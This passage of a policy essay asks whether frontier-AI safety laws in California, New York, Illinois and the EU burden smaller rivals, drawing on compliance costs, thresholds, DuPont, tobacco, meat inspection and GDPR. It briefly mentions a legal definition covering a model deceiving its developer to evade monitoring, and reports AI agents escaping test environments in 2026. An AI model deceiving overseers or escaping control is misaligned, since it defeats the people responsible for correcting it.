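| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for staff | Yes | No |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No |

The four duties that still apply to smaller frontier developers are light. The basic report has seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most developers publish these facts anyway when they release a model, and the law lets them include the report in a longer document.

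Developers will seldom have to file incident reports. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four events: death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's parameters; death or injury caused by the developer losing control of a model; actual harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must tell the state within 15 days, or the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

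SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the state cannot fine a smaller one under that law for ignoring these duties. Davis Polk, a law firm, reads New York's act the same way. Employees of a smaller developer in California can still sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. The attorney general might also try California's general unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other statutes, but a court could decide that SB 53's narrower penalty clause rules this out.

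Amodei's statement is slightly inaccurate, because SB 53 exempts smaller companies only from its expensive duties and its fines. The error does little to support Sacks's case, because the frontier rules don't apply to a company that has not trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. The rules therefore exclude nearly every AI startup, including those that build products on Claude or ChatGPT.

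It is less clear whether the laws cover startups that adapt open-weight models. SB 53 counts the computing power of the original training run plus any later adaptation by the developer. On a strict reading, a startup that makes a small change to someone else's huge model has therefore produced a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this startup has used very little. New York's law has the same wording. Illinois's definition omits it, so the startup's status there is slightly less certain. Even on the strict reading, a startup with less than $500 million in revenue would owe only the four light duties. Sacks complained about the burden on such startups in December 2026, but he was attacking a federal draft bill with a threshold ten times lower.

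His wider phrase, a "state regulatory frenzy", also covers laws that don't follow this pattern. New York requires operators of AI companions to remind users they are talking to a machine, and in October 2026 Hochul signed a law limiting how chatbots behave with minors, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Those laws regulate a product, so they can apply to small chatbot companies. They concern present harms to users, which the critics of extinction talk want legislators to address, and they are not evidence that warnings about catastrophe led to rules against startups.

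### How many companies the laws cover

There is no official list yet of the companies these laws bind. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the RAISE Act nor the state's announcement names any company. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. New York and Illinois must then publish the names of the companies that register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Infobae both name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register.

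For the others, an estimate has to start from the cost of reaching the computing threshold, because companies rarely publish how much computation went into a model. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost, but it's still far more than an ordinary startup can afford.

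Five companies almost certainly exceed both thresholds: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The laws count the revenue of Musk's other companies toward xAI's, so low revenue of its own would not exempt it. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and have ample revenue, but have disclosed less about the size of their training runs. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance could also qualify. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three state laws as covering "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world", because each applies wherever people in the state can use the model. Each state law therefore probably covers between five and a dozen large developers, and the lists would be nearly identical because the three laws set nearly the same thresholds.

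Perhaps almost no company has both a model above the computing threshold and revenue below $500 million. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it had a product, so it would be one if it has begun a large enough training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek might be another, but outsiders are unsure of its revenue and the size of its latest training runs. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so its full duties would have applied to a company like Safe Superintelligence once a model cost more than $100 million to train.

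The European rules cover many more companies. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ operations. That much computing costs about $140,000 by the same arithmetic, so dozens of companies must meet the basic duties. Some two dozen had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice by August 2025, including Google, OpenAI and several firms little known outside their own countries.

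The heavier European duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, or about $14 million of computing. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above that level. Probably ten to twenty companies have now built such models, including the French developer Mistral, which is much smaller than its American competitors. Sacks's complaint fits the European rules better than SB 53. Anthropic's praise for the EU code is therefore somewhat better evidence for him than its support for the California law.

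### What companies spend to comply

Nobody in this dispute has produced a good estimate of what compliance costs developers. The three state statutes contain no estimate, and the best-known European estimates concern a different part of the AI Act.

In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies studied the cost of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They broke the rules into tasks, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied by wages. Drawing on this work, the European Commission put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the same study to claim that the Act would cost Europe €31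 billion over five years. It applied the study's highest cost share, 17%, to AI investment in general. The study's researchers objected that this share applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were doing none of the required work already. Neither estimate covers general-purpose models, which were not in the draft law at the time.

There seems to be no estimate of similar standing for the state laws or for the EU's duties on general-purpose models. A rough estimate for the state laws has to start from the duties they impose. A large developer must write a framework that covers ten subjects, review it every year, explain any material change within 30 days, publish a risk summary with each new model and send the state a confidential summary every three months. It also needs a procedure for incidents and a channel for staff to raise concerns. If ten specialists at $400,000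 a year each can do all this, and the Illinois audit adds $2 million, the total is $6 million a year. That is 1.2% of revenue for a company that earns $501 million and about 0.01% for Anthropic. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten before the cost looked likely to drive a company out of business.

The leading companies probably pay less than this because, as Dickinson points out, the laws copy what they already do. California's and New York's legislators wrote in their findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. This advantage does newcomers little harm, though, since they can read half a dozen competitors' published frameworks before writing their own.

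Fees are a smaller worry. New York and Illinois will charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering the laws, but neither law specifies what the shares should be proportional to. If a state's office cost $10 million a year and divided the bill equally among eight developers, each would pay $1.25 million, which is trivial for Google but 0.25% of revenue for a company at the threshold. If the shares were based on revenue, the smallest developer would pay almost nothing. Regulators will have to choose a method, and a company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would prefer equal shares.

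Safeguards could cost companies much more than documents. The first version of Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, though the company has since reduced that greatly. This expense grows with every customer, so a rule requiring such filters would raise a rival's marginal cost, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory. SB 53 doesn't require them, and a company short of money can lawfully promise modest safeguards in its framework. The third group of critics dislikes this freedom, which also protects smaller competitors.

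### Four ways an exemption could fail

A growing company will eventually lose its exemption. California and New York look at revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in June 2027 has until the following January to comply. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days to start its yearly audits. That is little time to find an auditor, who must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. The Californian legislators who once wanted to wait until 2030 to require audits evidently doubted that enough such auditors existed. If they were right, a company that has just crossed the threshold will compete for auditors with Google and OpenAI.

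However, companies that succeed at the frontier don't stay near the $500 million revenue threshold for long. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $7 billion to $65 billion in less than a year. The extra duties would shape a company's prospects only if it spent about $140 million on a training run and then stayed near the threshold for years. There is no well-documented case of a company in that position.

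As training gets cheaper, the laws could come to cover companies that legislators never meant to include. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a run that costs $140 million today will cost $35 million in five years. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. Some of these will come from small companies. The revenue threshold in the state laws limits the effect, since such a company would have only the four light duties and face no fines. The EU has no revenue exemption, so its fixed thresholds are a more serious problem for small developers.

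The version of New York's act that Hochul first signed would have applied to more small companies. According to JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, which many startups can afford. The amended act drops the distillation clause. This helped small developers but left a gap, since a distilled model may have many of the abilities of the model it learned from.

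By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, so that "frontier developer" still means a company at the frontier and "large frontier developer" a well-resourced one. Only the legislature can make the changes. The legislature's findings contain support for both sides. One describes the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Another warns that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", which people who believe that modest laws prepare the way for strict ones can fairly cite.

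Open-weight developers fear that a law will hold them responsible for what strangers do with a model they cannot recall. SB 1047 gave them some reason to, because its duty of care extended to copies of a model that other people had adapted, unless those people had used a great deal of computing power themselves. SB 53 and its successors demand much less of open-weight developers. Releasing the weights counts as deploying the model, so a report has to accompany the release. But the developer's framework has to cover security only for unreleased weights, and the developer must report an incident only after discovering it. The law doesn't require developers to monitor what users do or to be able to switch the model off. Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone build a weapon remains lawful, provided the developer follows its own framework and doesn't mislead anyone about the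 danger.

New York's scope clause could cause trouble for open-weight developers. The act applies to frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, and a model may operate there because someone in Brooklyn downloaded it. A large American developer would have to comply, while New York would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese one, so the burden could fall unevenly. In Europe, free and open models are exempt from technical documentation only up to 10²⁵ operations used in training. Above that threshold, developers must also reduce serious risks, which is harder for a model that anyone can modify. Of all the rules in force, this risk-reduction requirement is the most likely to favour closed developers over open ones, although it also targets a danger that open models do pose.

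Customers could also undo the exemption. A bank that asks Anthropic for its safety framework might send the same questionnaire to a startup. So far, the only support for this claim comes from Airia, which sells AI governance software and would profit if companies believed it. Airia predicts that SB 315's obligations "will flow downstream through contracts and procurement" but offers no data. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself turn a business into a developer with duties, so the bank needs no paperwork from its suppliers to comply. The prediction is still plausible, because large customers sometimes demand more than the law requires and a startup cannot easily refuse them.

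### Evidence that could settle the question

Much of the missing evidence will appear by 2028. New York's list of registered companies will show early in 2027 whether the laws bind any companies besides the largest. Illinois requires large developers to publish their audit reports with appropriate redactions. The reports must assess internal controls and name the auditors, so outsiders should be able to estimate costs much better than they can today. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If the unit pursued the smallest registered companies first, the laws would burden the largest companies' rivals more than the text suggests.

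Economists often test whether a rule discourages growth by looking for bunching, an unusual number of companies just below a threshold. That method won't work with perhaps a dozen companies in the whole group, so researchers would have to study them one at a time. Sacks would have strong evidence if a developer with revenue between $500 million and a few billion could document compliance costs of, say, 5% of its revenue, or if a startup's board papers showed that it had cancelled a training run or turned away sales to stay under a threshold. If companies in that range spend less than 1%, and if customers are not asking startups for frameworks the law does not require startups to have, it will be hard to maintain that these state laws burden small rivals. The question would remain open for the EU's rules and for the federal draft, whose thresholds are ten times lower.

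## What happened in other industries when large firms backed regulation

Registers and audit reports may not show until 2028 whether the AI laws burden small rivals. Economists and historians can already see what happened in older industries when a leading firm supported rules for its own product or lobbied to reshape them.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US capacity to make them and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation.

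*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont resisted regulation for the next decade. The company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also asked Congress to wait two or three years and warned of the cost to the economy. According to *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, the company's chairman called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish" within weeks of that promise.

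Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, stopped using CFCs in its spray cans in 1975. Other companies followed, and federal agencies then moved to end this use of CFCs. European governments rejected the American approach, so European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. DuPont and the other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. The episode is a precedent for Sacks's warning that rules binding only American companies help their foreign competitors.

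By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified substitutes for CFCs, but some were too toxic and the others were too expensive to sell while CFCs remained legal. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new scientific reports made the danger look smaller. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year two of DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. One of them thought that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

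The company had a commercial reason too. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin profits. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the engineering skill and the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. Buyers could bear the price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. They had no reason to switch, but a law could give them one. A DuPont manager later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

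The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. DuPont had wanted a 20- to 30-year transition but preferred the treaty to a faster American law. Soon afterwards, aircraft measurements tied chlorine to the ozone hole, and in March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

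The Montreal Protocol helped large CFC producers at the expense of small ones, especially those in developing countries, which could not make the substitutes. Developing countries asked for access to the technology, but the treaty's members refused to make licensing compulsory. The large companies planned to specialise in different chemicals, which limited competition between them. This fits Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs. The public also gained. CFC use fell faster than DuPont had expected, and in 2022 the scientists who advise the United Nations on ozone forecast that the layer would recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

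DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for a new chemical. Congress put a windfall tax on CFCs and limited HCFCs, the transitional chemicals with which DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand. Maxwell and Briscoe report what the company expected to earn from the substitutes, not what it earned, so the size of its final gain is uncertain. They still think environmentalists should seek coalitions of "the green and the greedy" with companies that would profit from a good rule.

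### Philip Morris and the Food and Drug Administration

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, supported the 2009 law that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. Its rivals Reynolds American and Lorillard opposed the law. Philip Morris had fought the FDA's authority in the 1990s, but it was losing in court and in public opinion. In 1998 it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents.

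Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, so outsiders know unusually well what Philip Morris wanted. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) uses them to show that the company had planned for FDA regulation for more than a decade. Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan that began in 1996, was meant to restore the company's reputation as a "responsible company". A 1998 legal paper described a "reasonable" system in which the government would inform adults of the inherent risks of smoking and adults could continue to accept them. Glantz and colleagues infer that the company hoped to shift legal liability away from itself. In 1999, while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court, an internal presentation recommended working with regulators on unsettled scientific questions (*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food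 and Drug Administration*).

The 2009 Act lets the FDA limit marketing and order companies to reduce harmful ingredients. It also banned strawberry and other flavourings and required large picture warnings. According to *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, it banned labels such as "light" and "mild" as well. But the Act does not let the FDA ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine, and it left menthol out of the flavour ban. It also prevents states from setting their own product standards and gives the industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

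The clause of the 2009 US Tobacco Control Act most relevant to competition exempts every product on sale by 15 February 2007 from the approval that new products need. Philip Morris's Marlboro already led the market, and Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped the company by preserving the status quo. This was a prediction, published within weeks of the vote. They were not neutral, since one of them, Sharon Eubanks, had led the government's racketeering case against the industry.

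The benefits to the public came slowly and are hard to measure. Cigarette companies sued over the picture warnings, and an appeals court struck them down in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, and the companies won another delay in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, but it had already been falling for decades.

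Glantz and colleagues point to earlier bargains that looked like victories for public health. The 1965 law that put warnings on cigarette packets also stopped states from controlling cigarette advertising, and gave the companies a defence when sick smokers sued. In 1970 the companies accepted the removal of their advertisements from television and radio. The removal also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to air, which were hurting cigarette sales more than the advertisements were helping them.

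### The Chicago meat packers

In the 1880s a few Chicago companies, including Swift and Armour, began shipping refrigerated beef around the country at prices local slaughterhouses could not match. The first federal meat inspection law followed in 1891. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust*, traces the pressure for it partly to those slaughterhouses and to farmers who feared the power of the companies that bought their cattle. Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, a page from an institute opposed to most regulation, quotes his finding that "there is no evidence of a major health issue at that time" from beef. If he is right, small firms were using a health scare against large ones, the reverse of what Sacks alleges about AI.

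Patrick Newman, an economist and a fellow of the same institute, argues that the large packers then lobbied defensively until threatening bills became helpful ones. The 1906 law followed Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy packing houses. Federal investigators largely confirmed its account. Taxpayers paid for the inspectors under the law, and Newman counts this as a subsidy that mainly benefited the largest firms. He says that the cost of complying drove smaller competitors out of business and that consumers paid higher prices.

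This evidence is weaker than the evidence on DuPont. Refrigeration was already concentrating the industry before 1891, so it is hard to say how much of the later consolidation was due to inspection. The federal rules also covered only meat that crossed state lines or went abroad, which left out slaughterhouses with only local customers. By Newman's account, the packers' dominance weakened after the depression of 1920, and after the Second World War new companies with plants close to the cattle displaced most of the old ones.

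### What Europe's data protection law did to small firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018, limits how organisations collect and use personal data. It has almost no exemption for small firms, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Google and Facebook did not ask for the GDPR, so its effects show what a general rule can do to competition when no company has designed it to hurt rivals.

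Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times, from two days before enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began until December 2018. Each scan imitated a visitor from France and recorded which suppliers' servers the browser contacted. Within a week of enforcement beginning, the average number of suppliers per website fell 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

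The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Two firms with 50% each give 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index rose 17% for all suppliers together, from 146 to 171, and 25% in advertising, from 348 to 436. Websites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

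Most of this had faded by December. The overall index was back at 146, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The effect may have been temporary, or websites may have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. The study can't separate these explanations because it has only one scan from before the deadline and no group of websites that GDPR did not affect, since many sites outside Europe changed their practices too. The researchers therefore trust the one-week results more than the later ones. They also had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether websites paid more.

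The result somewhat supports the prediction that large customers will ask AI startups for safety documents the law does not require. The websites, not the regulators, chose which suppliers to drop, and they kept the big ones, perhaps because these offered better service or seemed legally safer.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported much larger effects. It followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Exits rose from about 100,000 apps a quarter to 600,000 around the start of enforcement, and roughly a third of all apps disappeared over about a year. These apps had on average only 3.3% of total usage, so the researchers worried more about the apps that developers never launched. Launches fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by nearly as much, since developers cannot predict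 which apps will succeed and fewer launches led to fewer successful apps. The researchers estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run.

Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of Oxford University think Google, not GDPR, caused the drop in apps that the paper describes. In their *Response* (2022), they pointed out that the paper had no control group and did not account for Google having begun to remove outdated apps from its store. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared from the store in a single day, more than a month before GDPR took effect. There was no comparable drop in Apple's store.

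Janßen and colleagues looked for an unaffected group but found none. In the year after GDPR, 42% of apps by European developers left the store, compared with between 38% and 50% of apps from six countries outside Europe. They attribute this to the law's reach beyond Europe, but Google's purge would produce the same pattern. They also found that apps asking for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave. This fits both explanations, since Google was removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

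Their finding about new apps is better supported, because the number of new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's purge cannot explain. But the decline began before enforcement started. The researchers attribute this to developers anticipating the law, though a maturing market could have caused the same decline. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. This is direct evidence of harm to small firms, but on a smaller scale than in the headline figures.

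### What separates the cases

| Case | Was the harm real? | What did the leading firms already have? | Were small firms exempt? | Who wrote the details? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, as measurements confirmed in 1987 and 1988 | Substitutes that would sell for more | No | Governments, with DuPont's advice; Congress later overrode its wishes |
| Tobacco | Yes | Popular brands that needed no approval | No, and new products faced a stricter test than old ones | Congress and health groups, in a compromise with Philip Morris |
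| Meat inspection | Doubtful in 1891, real in 1906 | Large plants | Only if they sold within one state | Congress, after lobbying by both sides |
| GDPR | Yes, though hard to measure | Compliance staff and services that websites trusted | Hardly at all | EU institutions |

A leading firm gained from the rule in every case, at least for a while, so its gain is not evidence of whether the rule was good. A better test is whether the harm was real. Groups that stood to profit backed both the CFC treaty and, if Libecap is right, the 1891 inspection law, but only the treaty dealt with a serious danger. DuPont stressed the scientific uncertainties while it sold CFCs and the risks of delay once it had committed itself to substitutes, so its statements were a poor guide to that danger. The science had also changed, and outsiders could tell because academic and government scientists had measured the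 chlorine themselves.

AI has no equivalent of those aircraft flights. The AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 show that developers can lose control of their systems, and independent researchers such as Hinton and Bengio share Anthropic's fears. But nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, and the companies run many of the most informative tests. The evidence on AI today is more like the evidence on ozone in 1986, when DuPont began supporting regulation, than in 1988, when scientists had largely resolved the doubt. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before then, and they turned out to be right.

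Anthropic's commercial position is very different from DuPont's. DuPont supported limits on a product that barely made money, whereas Anthropic's revenue from the models it wants regulated grew about ninefold in less than a year. Anthropic also has no substitute product that it could sell only with the help of a law. The nearest parallel would be a rule that kept capable open-weight models off the market, because their users would then have to pay for closed ones. SB 53 does not do this, but the testing that Amodei proposed in July 2026 might, depending on how regulators designed the tests.

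Exemptions can favor either small firms or incumbents. SB 53 exempts small developers, while the Tobacco Control Act exempted existing products and required new ones to get approval. A test that applies only before release would resemble the tobacco rule, because it would exempt every model already on sale. The advantage to incumbents would be much smaller, though, because a cigarette brand can sell for decades while an AI model falls behind its competitors within months. The leading AI companies would soon need approval for new models too, but a long wait would still hurt a startup with nothing on sale more.

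In the CFC case, the public's best protection was that the rules could still be changed. Congress taxed DuPont's windfall and restricted its HCFCs soon after the company helped bring in the treaty. But Congress took away the states' power over cigarette advertising in 1965 and restored it only in 2009. The equivalent risk in the AI debate is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Clark said in 2025 that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard. Such a standard could be stricter than SB 53, but if it were weak, states could not strengthen it.

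Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the Montreal Protocol was a model for other problems. The cost of replacing CFCs was spread over millions of refrigerators and air conditioners, while a few powerful companies expected to profit. They thought climate policy would be harder because its costs would fall on a few industries and its benefits would be spread over everyone. The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 did not test whether concentrated costs make regulation harder, because publishing safety frameworks costs companies little. Restricting powerful models would be more like climate policy, because the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one customers pay for. A model that can find security holes for a bank can also find them for a thief, and AI has no equivalent of the CFC substitutes that would keep the first use without the second.

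### How famous cases mislead

People remember DuPont because it surprisingly supported a ban on its own product, and because the ozone layer is a rare environmental success. They remember Philip Morris because the courts opened its files. Companies that backed minor rules with little effect rarely become case studies, so these examples can't show how often corporate support for regulation turns out well or badly. In the AI debate, admirers of Anthropic can also cite ozone and critics can cite tobacco, and both can describe their example accurately.

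DuPont's less famous record is mixed. In 1976, while fighting limits on CFCs, it helped Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, which called for testing of new chemicals at the makers' expense. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, later claimed that cooperation had produced a far better bill than all-out resistance would have. The Act favoured existing products, leaving about 62,000 chemicals already on the market without such a requirement. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade association to support a law that would cost it money by making companies pay to clean up abandoned hazardous waste.

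The GDPR studies avoid some of this bias because researchers measured thousands of websites and apps instead of picking a memorable company, but GDPR is only one law. For a fairer sample, researchers could take every major rule an agency issued in a past decade and record which companies supported each one. They could then compare prices, new entrants and the harm the rule was meant to reduce, ten years before and after each rule, for rules that leading firms supported and rules they opposed.

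## What AI companies asked governments for and what it cost them

Historians can compare what DuPont and Philip Morris said in public with what they planned in private. Nobody has opened the AI companies' files in that way, but their letters to legislators, testimony and lobbying reports are public, and they show which laws each company asked for and some of what it paid or gave up.

The table groups the main requests by likely effect and does not address motives. Some would restrict the company that made them, some would restrict its rivals more, and some would loosen the rules.

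| Date | Company | Request | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI | Keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category | Loosens rules |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Create a federal agency to license the most capable models | Binds itself, and perhaps newcomers more |
| July 2024 | Anthropic | Cut the state's enforcement powers in SB 1047 | Loosens rules |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Tells the governor that the amended SB 1047 probably does more good than harm | Binds itself |
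| Summer 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Reject SB 1047 | Loosens rules |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, Google | Pass a federal law that displaces state AI laws | Loosens rules |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Ban DeepSeek's models | Binds rivals more |
| May–June 2025 | Anthropic | Reject a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Binds itself |
| July 2025 | Meta | Refuses to sign the EU code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed | Loosens rules |
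| September 2025 | Anthropic | Pass SB 53 | Binds itself |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Tighten controls on chip exports to China | Binds rivals more |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Consider barring Chinese companies from all American frontier models | Binds rivals more, since Anthropic already refused to serve them |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Let governments block dangerous models | Binds itself, and perhaps open-weight developers more |
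| September 2026 | OpenAI | Regulate the most capable models and have independent examiners test them before release | Binds itself |

### OpenAI's changing requests

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Stigler expected established industries to want this kind of rule, because licensing limits who may enter the market. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman could run such a system. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six Senate hearings on AI oversight that began that day. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, so the senators learned about AI largely from companies they might regulate.

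A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep models like GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI therefore wanted strict rules for powerful future systems and light ones for the product it was already selling. West of the AI Now Institute criticizes the company's more recent requests on the same grounds.

By 2025 Altman had dropped his call for licensing. That March, OpenAI offered to cooperate with the Trump administration in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). It mainly wanted relief from state laws. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous." He changed direction again in September 2026, when he and Amodei both said that the most advanced models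 needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

OpenAI may have changed its mind for good reasons, since the models improved greatly over those three years. But its requests also followed the political mood in Washington until 2026, and its licensing proposal never burdened the company because Congress didn't act on it. In March 2025, OpenAI asked for fewer rules for itself and a ban on a competitor's product. Together, those two requests fit the charge of harming rivals more plainly than anything Anthropic has asked for, except perhaps its requests about chips.

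### Two California bills

Anthropic has also weakened a safety bill. In July 2024 it told the California Assembly that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models, and to stop the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred or was imminent. It thought the law should punish bad outcomes and let companies choose their methods. Legislators accepted much of this. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain.

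OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill the same day, arguing that safety rules should come from the federal government. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, also opposed it, while Musk urged legislators to pass it. Anthropic was therefore less hostile to the bill than most of its competitors, but it did not champion it. Amodei later told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" because precise testing requirements would soon be out of date. That is a reasonable worry in a fast-moving field, though companies facing regulation often make the same argument.

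The changes Anthropic sought helped every company the bill covered, including Anthropic's largest competitors, and placed no burden on small companies. This is evidence for the critics' claim that AI companies weaken rules, and against Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a week after legislators had narrowed the bill and four days before the deadline to pass it. That was too late for Anthropic to be the bill's main author, though its support may have helped persuade Newsom to sign. Amodei told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". He evidently expected the charge that Sacks made five weeks later. In its endorsement, Anthropic also asked for stronger rules in future, including more detail about companies' tests and a power for regulators to update the requirements. In August,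 OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU code, or a testing agreement with the federal government, as complying with the state's rules.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against the ban. The lobbying angered White House officials, who also resented the company's hiring of several former Biden administration officials. Companies often hire former officials for their influence, but these officials had worked for the party now out of power.

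According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senators tied the ban to federal money for broadband, then tried to shorten it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted with the majority.

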